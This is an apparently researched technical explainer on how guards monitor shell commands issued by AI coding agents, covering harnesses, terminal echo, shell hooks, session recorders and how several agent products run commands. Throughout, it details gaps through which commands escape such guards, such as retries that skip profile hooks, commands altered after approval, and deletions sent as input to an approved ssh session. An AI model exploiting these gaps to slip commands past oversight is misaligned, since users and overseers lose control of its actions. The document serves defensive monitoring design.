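# Runtime monitoring of shell commands issued by AI coding agents

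## How an agent's command reaches the computer, and where a guard can read it

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools to open and edit files, run programs and read their output. Many of its actions are shell commands. A shell, such as bash, zsh or PowerShell, is a program that interprets command lines and starts other programs. Runtime monitoring means checking those commands while the agent works, and many monitoring tools check the command's text.

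People want such guards because an agent's commands ordinarily run with the permissions of the user who launched it, so the agent can access whatever that user can. Some commands also cannot be undone, such as deleting files that have no backup.

### Model, harness and shell tool

A language model by itself only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "agent = model + harness". The harness is the program around the model. It receives the model's requests, carries them out and returns the results. It also manages the conversation history, the permission rules and any extensions. Harnesses differ widely in how much they check. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines of Python, gives the model a single bash tool, and its safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps.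 Codex, OpenAI's agent, combines policy rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, meaning operating-system limits on what a process can reach.

The model's request, called a tool call, is a structured message that names a tool and its arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search. A shell command on the user's machine instead goes through the harness, which is ordinary code that its owner can inspect and change. The command therefore always exists as text before it runs.

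In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduce the full description of a shell tool as the model receives it. They built the harness themselves for controlled comparisons, so it is only one example, but its parts are typical. The tool takes a command string, a working directory and a time limit (120 seconds by default, 600 at most). The harness passes the string to `/bin/sh -c`, which starts a shell to interpret it. The tool then returns the exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded, and any normal output or error messages the command printed.

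The same description contains a small permission policy. The harness refuses certain commands by default, including `rm -rf` (delete a folder and all its contents), `sudo` (act as administrator) and `git push`. Listed read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `git status`, run without a prompt. Everything else goes to an approval function, which can refer the decision to a person. The harness has the exact text of every command but very little information about its result. The description gives the side effects as "anything the command does", and the harness keeps no record of which files a command changed, so the description advises the model to run `git status` afterwards to find out.

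A dedicated editing tool is easier to supervise in this respect. In Fan and colleagues' harness, it takes a path, the old text and the new text as separate arguments, so the request identifies the file and the change, whereas a shell command puts everything into one string. However, agents can sometimes finish tasks in fewer actions using only the shell. When Fan and colleagues removed the dedicated tools and left only bash, the largest of their four models needed a median of 31 actions instead of 47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They suggest that capable models bundle several operations into one command or script. If that holds more widely, guards will have fewer but longer commands to read.

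### One command from request to output

If a user asks an agent to run a project's tests, the model might request `pytest && coverage report`, a line from the common patterns in Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation. `pytest` runs the tests, `coverage report` prints how much of the code they exercised, and `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds.

The model's reply contains a call to a tool named `bash`, with the command in one of its fields. The harness extracts the command, applies any rules it has, and passes the command to a shell. It can start a new shell for each command, as in Fan and colleagues' design. Anthropic's sample code instead keeps one bash process running, so a change of directory still holds for the next command. It sends commands to that process through a pipe, a one-way channel between programs. A pipe gives no end signal while the process is running,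 so the sample code has bash print a unique marker line after each command, and the harness reads output until that line arrives.

Other harnesses connect the shell to a pseudo-terminal, a software stand-in for the screen and keyboard of a classical terminal. The Linux manual's *pty(7)* describes it as a pair of virtual devices with a two-way channel between them. The shell receives whatever the controlling program writes as if someone had typed it, so writing a control-C interrupts the running program. Output from the shell and its programs travels back to the controlling program. Terminal windows and remote logins work the same way, so a guard designed for one of these uses can often attach to another.

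The shell now parses the line and finds two commands joined by `&&`. To run `pytest`, it creates a new process (a running program with its own memory and permissions). On Linux, that process calls `execve` to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, load the program. According to *EXECVE(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, the call passes the path of a program file, a list of argument strings and a list of environment variables, which are named settings such as the user's home directory. If the file is a script, its first line names an interpreter, and the kernel starts that interpreter with the script's path as an argument. Installers usually set up `pytest` as a Python script, so the single word in the tool call becomes something like `/usr/bin/python3 /usr/local/bin/pytest`, with paths that vary by machine.

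The process keeps the user's identity through the call, including the real user and group IDs. Only files with a special permission bit run under their owner's identity instead. The kernel therefore treats the agent's `pytest` and the user's own `pytest` as the same kind of event.

When the tests finish, `pytest` exits with a code. If the code is zero, the shell starts `coverage report` by the same steps; otherwise, it skips that command. The harness collects the output and sends it to the model as the result of the tool call. The model then either requests another command or answers the user.

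### Five observation points

A guard can read the command at five places along this route, called observation points. They differ in what information the guard gets and how late it gets it.

At the tool call, a guard can read the model's complete command string before any shell processes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users place a guard here with a hook, which is a user-supplied program or function that a harness or shell calls at a fixed moment. The hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and the command text. In an example from Anthropic, such a hook finds `rm -rf` in a command that would delete a build folder and refuses the call, while `npm test` never triggers the script. The string may also include commands that never run, such as `coverage report` in the test example when a test fails.

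Where the harness uses a pseudo-terminal, a guard can also read the bytes sent to the shell, which are in effect keystrokes and include anything the agent later types into a running program. The bytes coming back mix prompts, program output and, when something echoes the typed characters, the command itself. Reading this output does not delay the command. According to the Linux manual, data can take a moment to pass from one end of the pseudo-terminal to the other, so a command may already be running when its text appears in the output. A harness that uses only pipes, or passes the string directly to a new shell, has no terminal stream to read.

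Inside the shell, a hook can run just before each command. According to the bash manual's entry on `trap`, the command that installs such hooks, the DEBUG trap runs before every simple command, before loops and several other constructs, and before the first command in a shell function. In the test example, bash would run the hook before `pytest` and, if the tests pass, again before `coverage report`. A developer working on a debugger pointed out on the Zsh Mailing List that the variable holding the text for the hook contains the next command or statement rather than the typed line. In zsh, the hook runs once per "sublist", according to a manual passage quoted in another thread on that list. A sublist in zsh's grammar covers commands joined by `&&`, so the same line would trigger the hook only once. A hook can make either shell skip the coming command, but bash needs an extra option switched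 on.

The last point where a guard can read a command is when the kernel starts the process. At every earlier point, the guard reads text that a program has printed or still has to interpret. Here it gets the program file and the actual arguments. For example, a tool call might contain `ls *.py`, which lists the Python files in a folder. The shell replaces the pattern `*.py` with the matching names, so if the folder holds `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`, the kernel receives those two names. However, a guard at the kernel cannot tell from one process start whether the command was part of a longer line. It also does not detect commands that the shell carries out itself, such as `cd`, because they start no program.

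| Observation point | What the guard sees | Has the command started? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The model's whole command string, plus other arguments such as a time limit | No |
| Bytes sent to the terminal | Characters as if typed, for the shell or for a program already running | No, provided the guard holds the line back until it has decided |
| Bytes written back from the terminal | Prompts, program output, and the command's text if something echoes it | Usually; program output exists only after the start, and an echo may arrive too late |
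| Hook inside the shell | The text of the next command or statement, after the shell has divided up the line | No, though earlier commands in the same line may have finished |
| Process start in the kernel | The program file, its actual arguments and its environment variables | No, if the guard decides within the kernel call; yes, if it only receives a notice afterwards |

### Gates, observers and their errors

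A text-level guard is a monitor that judges a command by its text, without observing what the resulting processes do. It can work at any point in the table except the process start. Some text-level guards compare the command with a list of patterns, and others send it to a second language model.

A guard can stop a command only if it is a gate, meaning that the command needs its approval to run. An observer only watches and reports. The quickstart exercise in Anthropic's *hooks guide* installs an observer, a hook that logs each of the agent's shell commands. This hook runs just before the tool call, when another hook could refuse the command. Claude Code also has a hook that runs after a tool has completed. A refusal at that point is too late to stop the command, but the hook's message still reaches the model and may affect what it does next. Logs are mainly useful for working out afterwards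 what went wrong, and Anthropic recommends recording each command before it runs so that one that hangs or breaks the session is still logged.

The same documentation includes a short gate that admits only commands whose first word is on an approved list. Anthropic describes it as "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and assigns real control to isolation, that is, to running the whole session in a container or a virtual machine. This is a vendor's verdict on its own sample code and not a measurement. To measure a guard one has to count two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless command that the guard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful command that it lets through. (For an observer, read "flags" in place of "blocks".)

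An invented example shows how the two kinds of error interact. An agent issues 1,010 commands, of which 10 are harmful. The guard blocks 9 of the harmful commands and misses 1, a false-negative rate of 10 per cent. It also blocks 20 of the 1,000 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. Even at that low rate, 20 of the guard's 29 interruptions, more than two thirds, are mistaken. If its owner tightens the rules so that the guard catches all 10 harmful commands but also blocks 60 harmless ones, six of every seven interruptions are mistaken.

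The proportions come more from the rarity of harmful commands than from flaws in the guard. When an agent mostly runs tests and lists files, even an accurate guard has many chances to flag a harmless command by mistake. A published detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, since a guard that blocked every command would also catch every harmful one.

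## Interactive shells, with and without echo

A guard can read a whole command at once when the harness passes it to a new shell as a finished string. A live terminal instead carries single characters in both directions. The finished command line exists only in the memory of the program reading the keyboard, so a guard has to reconstruct the line or get it from that program. The difficulty depends largely on echo, the display of typed characters on the terminal, and on whether the kernel or the reading program produces it.

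### Kernel echo and line editors

On Linux, two terminal settings control how the kernel handles typed text. With `ECHO` on, the kernel copies each typed character back to the screen. With `ICANON` on, the terminal is in line mode, so the kernel holds the characters until the user presses Enter, then passes them to the program. In this mode the kernel also handles basic editing keys, such as backspace to remove the last character and control-U to remove the whole line. A guard that reads the keystrokes can apply the same rules to reconstruct the line the program receives.

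Most interactive shells do their own line editing. Bash uses the readline library, zsh uses its built-in editor, zle, and PowerShell uses the PSReadLine module. While readline or zle waits at a prompt, both settings are off. The editor receives each key as the user presses it, updates its own copy of the line and redraws it on the screen. When the user presses Enter, the editor restores the earlier settings, so a program that the command starts has ordinary kernel echo again. (PSReadLine works in a similar way, although Windows has its own console settings.) A user at a bash prompt sees every character even though `ECHO` is off, so a guard cannot conclude from that setting that the typed text is invisible.

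A line editor also offers many more editing features than the kernel. Microsoft's *about psreadline* lists syntax colouring, multi-line editing, customisable key bindings, and predictions of what the user is about to type. In PSReadLine, bash-style completion is the default in one editing mode and optional in another, so pressing Tab can produce different text in two sessions on the same computer.

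### Twelve bytes for a 25-character command

Suppose a user's last command in bash was `pytest tests/unit`, which runs one folder of tests. The user next wants to run the tests in `tests/integration`, and can do so in five steps at the keyboard.

| Keys pressed | Bytes sent to the terminal | Line held by the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Up arrow | Escape, `[`, `A` | `pytest tests/unit` |
| Backspace, four times | Four delete characters | `pytest tests/` |
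| `int` | `i`, `n`, `t` | `pytest tests/int` |
| Tab | One tab character | `pytest tests/integration/` |
| Enter | One carriage return | (bash runs the line) |

The user has sent 12 bytes, and bash runs a 25-character command. Only the letters `int` occur in both. Bash took the program's name from its history and most of the folder's name from the disk. A guard that searched these keystrokes for `pytest` would not find it.

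The bytes the shell sends back are not much more useful if a guard reads them as plain text. Readline prints the recalled line, moves the cursor back and erases four letters, prints `int` as the user types it, and then adds `egration/`. The path `tests/integration/` may not appear in one piece in that output, because it is complete on the screen only after the terminal carries out the erasures.

### Three ways to recover the line

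One remedy is to replay the keystrokes in a copy of the line editor. The copy would need the same inputs as the real editor: the shell's history, the user's key bindings, the names of the files in the current folder, and the completion functions, some of which run other programs to generate suggestions. In a remote session, all of these are on the remote machine. If any of them is out of date, the guard checks a different line from the one that runs and doesn't detect the mismatch. The advantage of monitoring at this point is that the guard can still stop a command from running by withholding the Enter key.

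A guard can instead keep a virtual copy of the screen, apply every cursor movement and erasure to it, and read the text after the prompt. This also works for commands recalled from history or filled in by completion, because the editor has already drawn the result. Only a guard that also controls the input can hold back Enter, wait for the screen to settle, and read the command before the shell runs it.

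Reading commands from the screen can also introduce errors. The guard has to know where the prompt ends, which it can learn from shell integration markers, invisible sequences that the shell prints around prompts and commands. Long lines wrap or scroll. PSReadLine displays its predictions on the same line as the typed text, in a different colour, so a guard that ignored colour would read a prediction as part of the command. The screen also shows the line before the shell has finished interpreting it. In bash, for example, `!!` stands for the previous command, and bash substitutes that command only after Enter is pressed.

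The most reliable remedy is to get the command from the shell itself, through a hook. The shell has access to its own history and completions and doesn't need to detect a prompt to find the command line. However, someone has to install the hook in every shell the guard covers, including those on remote machines. The hook also runs inside the shell it monitors, with the same permissions, so whoever controls the session can generally change it. It is therefore better suited to catching mistakes than to containing a hostile user.

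### ShellMon, a guard on the input side

Installing hooks is often impractical for a phone app for remote logins, because users connect to servers that nobody has prepared. Chen (2026) gives this reason in *How we built ShellMon* for rejecting a wrapper on every server. The account below comes from Chen, who founded TermAI, the app that contains ShellMon, and it includes no counts of false positives or false negatives.

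ShellMon checks a command line on the phone before the app sends it to the server. It first standardizes the line by removing redundant quoting and splitting it at separators such as `&&`. It then breaks each part into words and compares them with a list of rules. Every rule includes a plain-language reason, which the app shows when it blocks a command.

Chen also considered having a language model make the decision. According to the account, this would have added 300 to 800 milliseconds per keystroke, whereas rule matching takes less than one, works offline and produces decisions anyone can check. Chen used the language model only to explain blocks the rules had already made. The account also describes the model as overcautious because it blocked `find . -delete`. That is a doubtful example of a false positive, since the command deletes everything beneath the current folder and many users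 would want a warning first. A developer who counts such a block as an error will report a higher false-positive rate for the same guard than one who counts it as a success.

Chen calls ShellMon "a safety net, not an access control" and states limits that come from its reliance on reading text. It checks how the user starts a script but cannot read the script's contents, it can miss dangerous parts of long pipelines, and it will not stop someone determined to wipe their own server.

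Chen does not explain how ShellMon handles history recall and completion, which the shell on the server normally performs. If the user in the `pytest` example were working from a phone and the app sent each keystroke to the server, the phone would hold only the 12 bytes, and the finished line would exist only on the server. This problem does not arise if the user writes the whole line in the app before sending it. Chen's code sample fits that arrangement because it takes a complete command string as input.

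### Hooks in bash, zsh and PowerShell

Suppose a guard runs as a hook on bash's DEBUG trap, and a user enters `cp -r notes backup && rm -r notes`, which copies a folder and then deletes the original. Readline passes the finished line to bash, which parses it. Before running the copy, bash stores `cp -r notes backup` in the variable `BASH_COMMAND` and runs the hook. By default, bash ignores the hook's exit code, so the hook can only report. If the `extdebug` option is on, bash skips the command when the hook returns a non-zero exit code. The option also makes the hook run in shell functions and in subshells, which are copies of the shell that run part of a line.

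Bash treats the skipped command as successful, so after `&&` it moves on to the deletion. The hook runs again, now with `rm -r notes` as its text, and has to block that command separately. If its rules block the copy but allow the deletion, the user loses the folder and has no backup. A guard that uses this hook should therefore record that it has blocked part of a line and block the rest too.

In zsh, the usual hook is a function named `preexec`, which zsh calls after reading a line and before running it. Zsh passes it three versions of the line: the text as the user entered it, a shortened one-line version, and the full text about to run. The last two have aliases (user-defined short names for longer commands) expanded. This is more than bash supplies, and because the hook receives the whole line, it can check a deletion together with the copy that precedes it. But zsh runs the line whatever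 exit code the function returns, so `preexec` can report commands but not block them. To block commands in zsh, a guard needs to use the shell's own debug trap or replace `accept-line`, the command that zsh's line editor (zle) runs when the user presses Enter.

PSReadLine offers the same opportunity to PowerShell users, who can attach their own function to the Enter key. AI Productivity's *How to Lock Down VS Code Terminal Commands* summarises a guard of this kind for AI agents that work in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. A custom terminal profile loads the guard when the terminal opens. When the user or an agent presses Enter, the guard's function runs instead of the normal one and reads the line from PSReadLine's buffer, including any text recalled from history or filled in by completion. It splits the line at semicolons and compares each command with a set of allow rules.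 The rules can permit `git status` but not `git push --force`, which can overwrite other people's work on a shared repository. If every command passes, the function accepts the line. Otherwise it clears the line before PowerShell receives it.

Such a function accepts or refuses the entire line, so it cannot refuse the first half of a command and let the second half run. It can also print a warning when it refuses. Without a warning, an agent gets back an empty prompt and may try again. According to AI Productivity, a person must authenticate to turn the guard off, and the guard has worked in tests on Windows and Ubuntu, though the summary contains no error counts.

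The guard is available only where PSReadLine is. Microsoft lists the standard Windows console, Windows Terminal and Visual Studio Code as supported, but not the Windows PowerShell ISE, an older script editor. All three hooks work only if the right shell reads the text.

### Passwords, pipes and programs that are not shells

A password prompt is the most familiar example of input without echo. Sudo, the administrator tool, reads a password as most Unix programs do, by turning off echo until the user presses Enter. According to the sudoers manual published online by Arch Linux, some users mistake the lack of display for a crash, and sudo has an option to give visual feedback for each key. By default, sudo refuses to run if it needs a password and cannot turn echo off.

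During such a prompt, a guard that reads the terminal's output receives only the prompt. A guard that reads the input receives the password in plain text. Unless it recognises that the text is a password, it will treat it as a command and may log it or send it to an outside language model for review. A shell hook avoids this problem because the shell is waiting for sudo to finish and does not call the hook for text that sudo reads.

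Input can also reach a shell through a pipe, without a terminal, as in Anthropic's sample code. The kernel then doesn't echo or edit the input, and bash doesn't start readline. This makes the input easier to guard than terminal input, since the shell parses exactly the bytes that are sent. Because piped input bypasses the terminal, sudo has separate settings for recording keystrokes (`log_ttyin`) and input from a pipe or file (`log_stdin`). `log_ttyin` has no effect without a terminal, for example when someone runs a single remote command over `ssh`.

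Recording a pipe can change which commands run. To log standard input, sudo intercepts the command's input and consumes whatever arrives, whether or not the command reads it. The sudo manual gives the example of a script that runs `sudo echo testing` and then `echo done`. If the user gives the shell the script's file name, both lines run. If the shell reads the script through standard input instead, sudo consumes the rest of the script as input for the first command, and `echo done` never runs. The manual's remedies include giving the first command an empty input and turning off standard input logging for commands that do not need it.

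A terminal can also deliver text to a program other than the shell. If a user starts `psql`, a client for PostgreSQL databases, and types `DROP TABLE orders;`, which deletes a table and all its data, a shell hook reports only the `psql` command and nothing more until the session ends. A guard that monitors keystrokes receives the statement, but rules written for shell commands do not cover it. Such a guard can also raise false alarms. If someone writing installation notes in a text editor types `rm -r build`, the guard will flag a deletion that never happens.

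To avoid both errors, a guard has to identify which program is reading the input. Shell hooks help because they can mark when a command begins and when the shell returns to its prompt. ShellMon addresses a related problem, detecting when a command it launched is waiting for an answer. It has the shell print a marker with random characters after each command, much as Anthropic's sample code does. If the marker has not appeared and the output has stopped at a line ending in something like `[Y/n]`, ShellMon treats the program as waiting and can send an answer automatically. This is still a guess based on printed text, since a program that only pauses after printing such a line looks the same.

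Which program receives typed input can also depend on configuration. Since version 1.9.14, sudo by default runs a command in a new pseudo-terminal when the user is at a terminal. As a side effect, sudo reads any keys the user presses while the command is running, even if the command never reads the keyboard. Without that setting, the shell would run any line the command left unread once the command finished.

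Recording database queries at the connection is more dependable. Teleport, a product that companies use to give staff access to servers and databases, records the actual queries when the connection goes through its database service. If the same person starts `psql` in an ordinary remote login, Teleport's standard recording contains only what appeared on the terminal.

### What terminal recorders keep

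Administrators were recording terminal sessions long before coding agents, and the makers of the recorders have had to decide what to do about passwords. The tools differ in whether they record input, output or both. Linux-PAM's *pam_tty_audit(8)* documents `pam_tty_audit`, a login module that has the kernel record typed input for chosen users. Sudo can record both input and output for the commands that run through it. The tlog package, which Red Hat's *Recording sessions* describes for its Linux distribution, can also record both, and Teleport records the output of remote logins.

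| Recorder | Default | Treatment of passwords typed without echo |
|---|---|---|
| Linux-PAM's `pam_tty_audit` | Records no terminal input until an administrator enables it for a user | Leaves them out unless the administrator adds `log_passwd` |
| Sudo (2022) | Records neither input nor output | Includes them once input logging is on, unless the administrator turns off `log_passwords` |
| Red Hat's tlog | Leaves terminal input out of its recordings | Leaves them out; with input recording on, stores them in plain text |
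| Teleport, remote logins | Records all terminal output and no input | Normally leaves them out, because nothing displays them |

The kernel treats input as a password, and `pam_tty_audit` leaves it out, when `ECHO` is off and `ICANON` (line mode) is on. Checking `ECHO` alone would also exclude nearly every command entered at a bash prompt, because readline turns echo off too. The `ICANON` check keeps those commands in the log because readline also turns line mode off, while a password prompt normally leaves it on.

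The rule fails for remote sessions, as the Linux-PAM manual warns. When a user logs in to another machine with `ssh`, the local `ssh` program takes the local terminal out of line mode and forwards every key. A remote program may then turn off echo on its own machine to ask for a password, but the local kernel checks only the local settings, so it records the password. The manual also notes that every process inherits the audit setting from the process that started it. If an audited administrator restarts a background service, the service stays audited and the kernel may keep recording other people's input to it. Because the log contains keystrokes, a reader checking which tests the user ran in the `pytest` example would find the arrow key, the four deletions, `int` and a tab.

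Sudo's developers show how input recording can capture passwords. In a worked example for version 1.9.10, they turn on recording of both input and output, open an administrator's shell and change the password of a user called `bla`. Playing the session back shows only what was on the screen, but the separate input file contains `passwd bla^Mblabla^Mblabla^M^D`, where `^M` stands for Enter and `^D` for the key that closes the shell. The new password, `blabla`, appears twice. When the developers turn off `log_passwords` and repeat the exercise, the file has asterisks in both places.

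Sudo decides what to hide by searching the output for a pattern, by default the word "password" with a small or capital P. After a match, it writes stars in place of the input until the user presses Enter or the program prints another character, according to the original change by sudo's maintainer, Miller (2022), in *sudo changeset 13754:5fa969cfdef4*. This fails if a program prints a star for each typed character, because the first star ends the masking. Sudo documents this limitation. Masking would also fail for a prompt that asks for a "PIN" or uses another language, unless the administrator adds a pattern. Sudo's masking thus depends on the wording of the prompt, while the kernel's depends on the state of the local terminal.

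In October 2025, Miller changed the development version of sudo so that it logs passwords only if an administrator enables this (*sudo_logsrvd*, 2025). The latest version on Sudo's release list in July 2026, 1.9.17p2, did not include the change. For current installations, the manual warns that the input log stores passwords unencrypted and advises that recording the output is enough in most cases.

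Teleport's standard recorder follows that advice. Teleport says its recordings are meant to show what the user saw, so they can miss what the user did. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* explains that when a user runs a script, the recording contains the script's output but not the commands inside it, and that text typed while echo is off is not recorded. The displayed text of a command can also differ from what runs. Teleport offers a second recorder that logs the processes themselves, but it is off by default.

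None of these four recorders refuses a command because of what it contains. Sudo buffers its logs by default, so an administrator must change a setting to follow a session live. Teleport ends a session only when it is in synchronous mode and cannot store an event. In asynchronous mode, the session continues and Teleport uploads the recording afterwards. Teleport can also have a language model summarise the finished recording, but by then every command in it has already run.

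## Shells driven by agents

A coding agent's harness passes most commands directly to a shell, often without a terminal, so a guard that intercepts the Enter key or reads the finished line from the screen can't check them. Which guards still work depends on how the harness starts the shell, and current products do this in four ways.

### Four arrangements

The simplest method is to start a new shell for each command and collect the output through pipes. The harness runs something like `bash -c "pytest tests/unit"`, and the shell exits when the command finishes. Bash treats this shell as non-interactive, so there is no echo or line editing, as with piped input. Bash also skips `~/.bashrc`, the startup file where users usually keep their aliases and hooks. Any guard that a user installed there doesn't load, and bash gives no warning. For example, some users define `rm` as an alias for `rm -i`,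 which prompts before each deletion, but in the agent's shell `rm` deletes without prompting. The kernel's log of typed input, `pam_tty_audit`, also stays empty because it covers only terminals.

A harness can instead keep one shell running, as Anthropic's sample code does, so that the working directory and variables carry over from one command to the next. If the commands arrive through a pipe, this shell is also non-interactive and does not echo commands or read `.bashrc`. A hook that the harness installs at the start stays active for the whole session, but a guard at the tool call can no longer judge each command separately. If the agent has moved to `/srv/shared` and ten commands later runs `rm -r build`, the text is the same as it would be in the project folder. The guard has to track the directory itself or query the shell for it.

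In the third arrangement, the harness runs the command in a pseudo-terminal and lets the agent send more input later. A pseudo-terminal alone doesn't make a shell interactive, so `bash -c` still skips `.bashrc` unless the harness adds an option. Kernel echo is normally on, so the agent's later input appears in the output unless the program turns echo off. The first command doesn't appear, because the harness passes it as an argument, not as keystrokes. Guards on the Enter key don't take effect either, because a shell started with `-c` never waits at a prompt.

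The fourth arrangement uses the editor's visible terminal. The shell is interactive, loads the user's normal startup files and echoes the command through its line editor. Bash's DEBUG trap, zsh's `preexec` and the Enter-key guard for PowerShell all work if the startup files install them. The user can also watch the terminal and type into it.

For bash, the startup files depend on the options the harness chooses:

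| How bash starts | Startup files it reads |
|---|---|
| `bash -c`, or bash reading commands from a pipe | None, unless the variable `BASH_ENV` names one |
| `bash -lc` (login shell) | `/etc/profile`, then the first it finds of `~/.bash_profile`, `~/.bash_login` and `~/.profile` |
| `bash -i -c` (interactive shell) | `~/.bashrc` |
| Bash in a terminal window | `~/.bashrc`, or the login files if the terminal starts a login shell |

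Non-interactive bash shells read the file named in `BASH_ENV` when they start, so a hook for an agent's shells can go in that file. Login files are less reliable. Many load `.bashrc`, but Ubuntu's standard `.bashrc` returns within its first few lines if the shell is not interactive. Zsh always reads `~/.zshenv`, but it reads `~/.zshrc` only in interactive shells.

### The OpenDev pipeline

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent, in enough detail to follow a command through the harness. OpenDev's `run_command` tool has six stages.

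The first stage checks the command's text. The harness looks up whether this class of command needs approval, compares the command with patterns the user has marked as safe, and blocks any command that matches a fixed list of dangerous patterns. The list, which users cannot override, includes `sudo`, deleting the whole file system, and piping a downloaded script straight into a shell.

In the second stage, the harness prepares the command. For package tools that often prompt for input, such as `npm init` and `npx`, it puts `yes |` in front, which sends the program an endless stream of `y` responses. For Python commands, it sets a variable that makes Python print its output immediately.

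The harness prepares the command after the guard checks it, so the command that runs can differ from the one the guard approved. For example, `npx` can download a package and run a program from it. The harness confirms the download in advance, and the downloaded program would normally inherit the same stream of answers. A standing "y" is useful only for yes-or-no questions. `npm init` asks for a package name and would take "y" as the name. A harness could prevent the mismatch between approved and executed commands by checking the prepared command instead of the original.

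The third stage detects development servers, which run until someone stops them. A harness that waits for one to finish will wait forever. OpenDev compares the command with 16 patterns for common server frameworks and moves any match to the background, even if the model's call specified the foreground. Its first version gave every command a fixed time limit, which always killed development servers. Like any text rule, the patterns can miss cases, and a server that matches none of them stays in the foreground.

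In the fourth stage, the harness gives each background command a pseudo-terminal, so that progress bars and similar output appear as they would on a screen. It gives each foreground command pipes and its own process group, so that it can stop the command and everything the command started. Foreground commands also run in a new session without a controlling terminal, so a program such as `ssh` cannot open the user's terminal to ask for a password.

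The fifth stage handles the output. OpenDev streams it to the user's screen as it arrives but caps the stored result at 30,000 characters. If the output exceeds that limit, OpenDev keeps only the first and last 10,000 characters. A warning in the middle of a long build log may therefore reach the user but not the model.

The last stage sets time limits of 60 seconds without output and 600 seconds in total. The harness therefore kills a program that prompts for input and then prints nothing for 60 seconds.

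For background commands, the agent has three more tools. One lists the running tasks, one returns the last 100 lines of a task's output, and one ends a task, by force if it hasn't stopped after five seconds. None of them sends input, so the agent cannot type into a running program even though OpenDev uses pseudo-terminals. Every shell command it issues therefore goes through the first stage as text. Bui gives no error counts for those checks and lists quantitative evaluation as future work.

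### How current products run commands

Claude Code combines the first two arrangements, according to Anthropic's tools reference as of October 2026. Each Bash command runs in a separate process. A change of directory carries over to the next command if it stays within the project or another folder the user has added, but variables do not. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the user's startup file, saves the aliases, functions and shell options it defines, and applies them to every command. A protective alias for `rm` is therefore present in Claude Code's shells, though it would be missing from a plain `bash -c`. A guard built on a DEBUG trap is probably absent, because a trap is not an alias, a function or a shell option.

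On macOS and Linux, Claude Code by default searches files by running `find` and `grep` through the Bash tool. These searches reach the user's hooks and permission rules as ordinary shell commands, so a guard has more harmless commands to let through.

Claude Code's PowerShell tool doesn't load PowerShell profiles, so the Enter-key guard from the previous section would never start. Rules for the Bash tool also don't apply to the PowerShell tool. Claude Code therefore turns the PowerShell tool off when it finds a Bash deny rule on a Windows machine with Git Bash installed, to stop the agent from doing in PowerShell what the user has forbidden in Bash. Users can override this.

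OpenAI's Codex has two ways of running commands. A sample log in OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* shows the first, `bash -lc ls`, which starts a new login shell for one command. The second began with a source code change, *Unified execution (#3288)*, which added an experimental pseudo-terminal with a session number that later calls can reuse. After a further change, *chore: align unified_exec (#5442)*, the agent starts a command with `exec_command` and sends input to it with `write_stdin`. In the `exec_command` call, the agent can specify which shell to use and whether it should be a login shell. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* listed the second method as a feature that users can turn on or off, so a guard tested on one Codex installation may miss later input on another.

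Visual Studio Code (VS Code) has steadily given agents more interactive use of the terminal. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the tool for running terminal commands was now part of the editor itself, with warnings about shell integration and regular checks on the output of long tasks. The January 2026 release added time limits for background commands and ways to wait for them or kill them (GitHub, 2026). Version 1.115 added `send_to_terminal`, which lets an agent continue an interaction it has begun, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Updates Boost AI Agents Terminal Control and Copilot Workflow* (2026).

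By May 2026, agents could read from and write to "any open terminal", as GitHub (2026) wrote of the April releases. Taken literally, this includes a terminal that the user opened for something else and left connected to a server or a database. A guard that has followed only the agent's own tool calls has no record of what is running there.

Roo Code, an extension for VS Code, has two settings for running commands. According to the February 2026 version of its *Terminal Shell Integration*, the recommended setting uses a background process that bypasses the shell profile and shell integration. The other setting uses the visible terminal and loads the profile. If shell integration doesn't start in the visible terminal within 15 seconds, Roo Code retries the command in the background process. A guard in the user's profile would cover the first attempt but not the retry. The user sees a chat notice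 that live output and exit codes may be limited, but nothing to indicate that the guard no longer applies.

In the visible terminal, Roo Code sometimes changes what the shell receives. If someone has left a half-typed line at the prompt, Roo Code first sends control-C to clear it, which its documentation warns can interrupt a running process. An optional PowerShell workaround adds a second statement to every command so that Roo Code gets a reliable signal when the command ends. A guard at the tool call would not check the added statement, but the Enter-key guard would, and it would block the whole line unless its rules allowed that statement.

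Kilo Code's *Terminal Shell Integration*, as of July 2026, describes the second arrangement. The harness starts and manages a persistent shell itself, with a default limit of two minutes per command, and works the same way in the command-line program and the VS Code extension. Before running each command, the harness parses it to find the files it refers to and flag any outside the project. Because Kilo Code doesn't use the editor's terminal for these commands, a guard that loads with a VS Code terminal profile doesn't cover them.

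Google's Gemini CLI is harder to compare because, according to Bui, Google has not published a technical report on its design decisions.

### Input to a program that is already running

Suppose a user has an allow rule for `ssh build-server`, and the harness lets the agent send input to a running command. The agent connects, then sends `cd /srv/releases`, `ls` and `rm -r 2024`. A guard that checks only the tool for starting commands receives only `ssh build-server`, like the shell hook in the `psql` example. The deletion happens on another machine, in a shell with its own startup files and permissions. The user's rule allowed a connection and can hardly be read as permission to delete old releases.

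The agent could have done the same work with one command, `ssh build-server 'rm -r /srv/releases/2024'`, and the guard would have received the full text before anything ran. Many interactive programs can also take their input as part of the command that starts them. For example, `psql -c` takes a database statement, and `python3 -c` takes a short program. A team that relies on a text-level guard can instruct its agents to use these forms and require approval whenever an agent starts the interactive version.

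If later input is necessary, the guard has to check that too. Codex makes this possible because `write_stdin` is a separate tool call, so a guard can read the text before the program receives it. However, the text alone often doesn't show what the input will do. An agent that answers "y" may be agreeing to install a missing library or to erase a disk, and an agent choosing from a menu may send only an arrow key. To judge such input, a guard also needs the waiting program's most recent output. A person approving the input needs it too, so the harness should display the last lines of the terminal next to the input.

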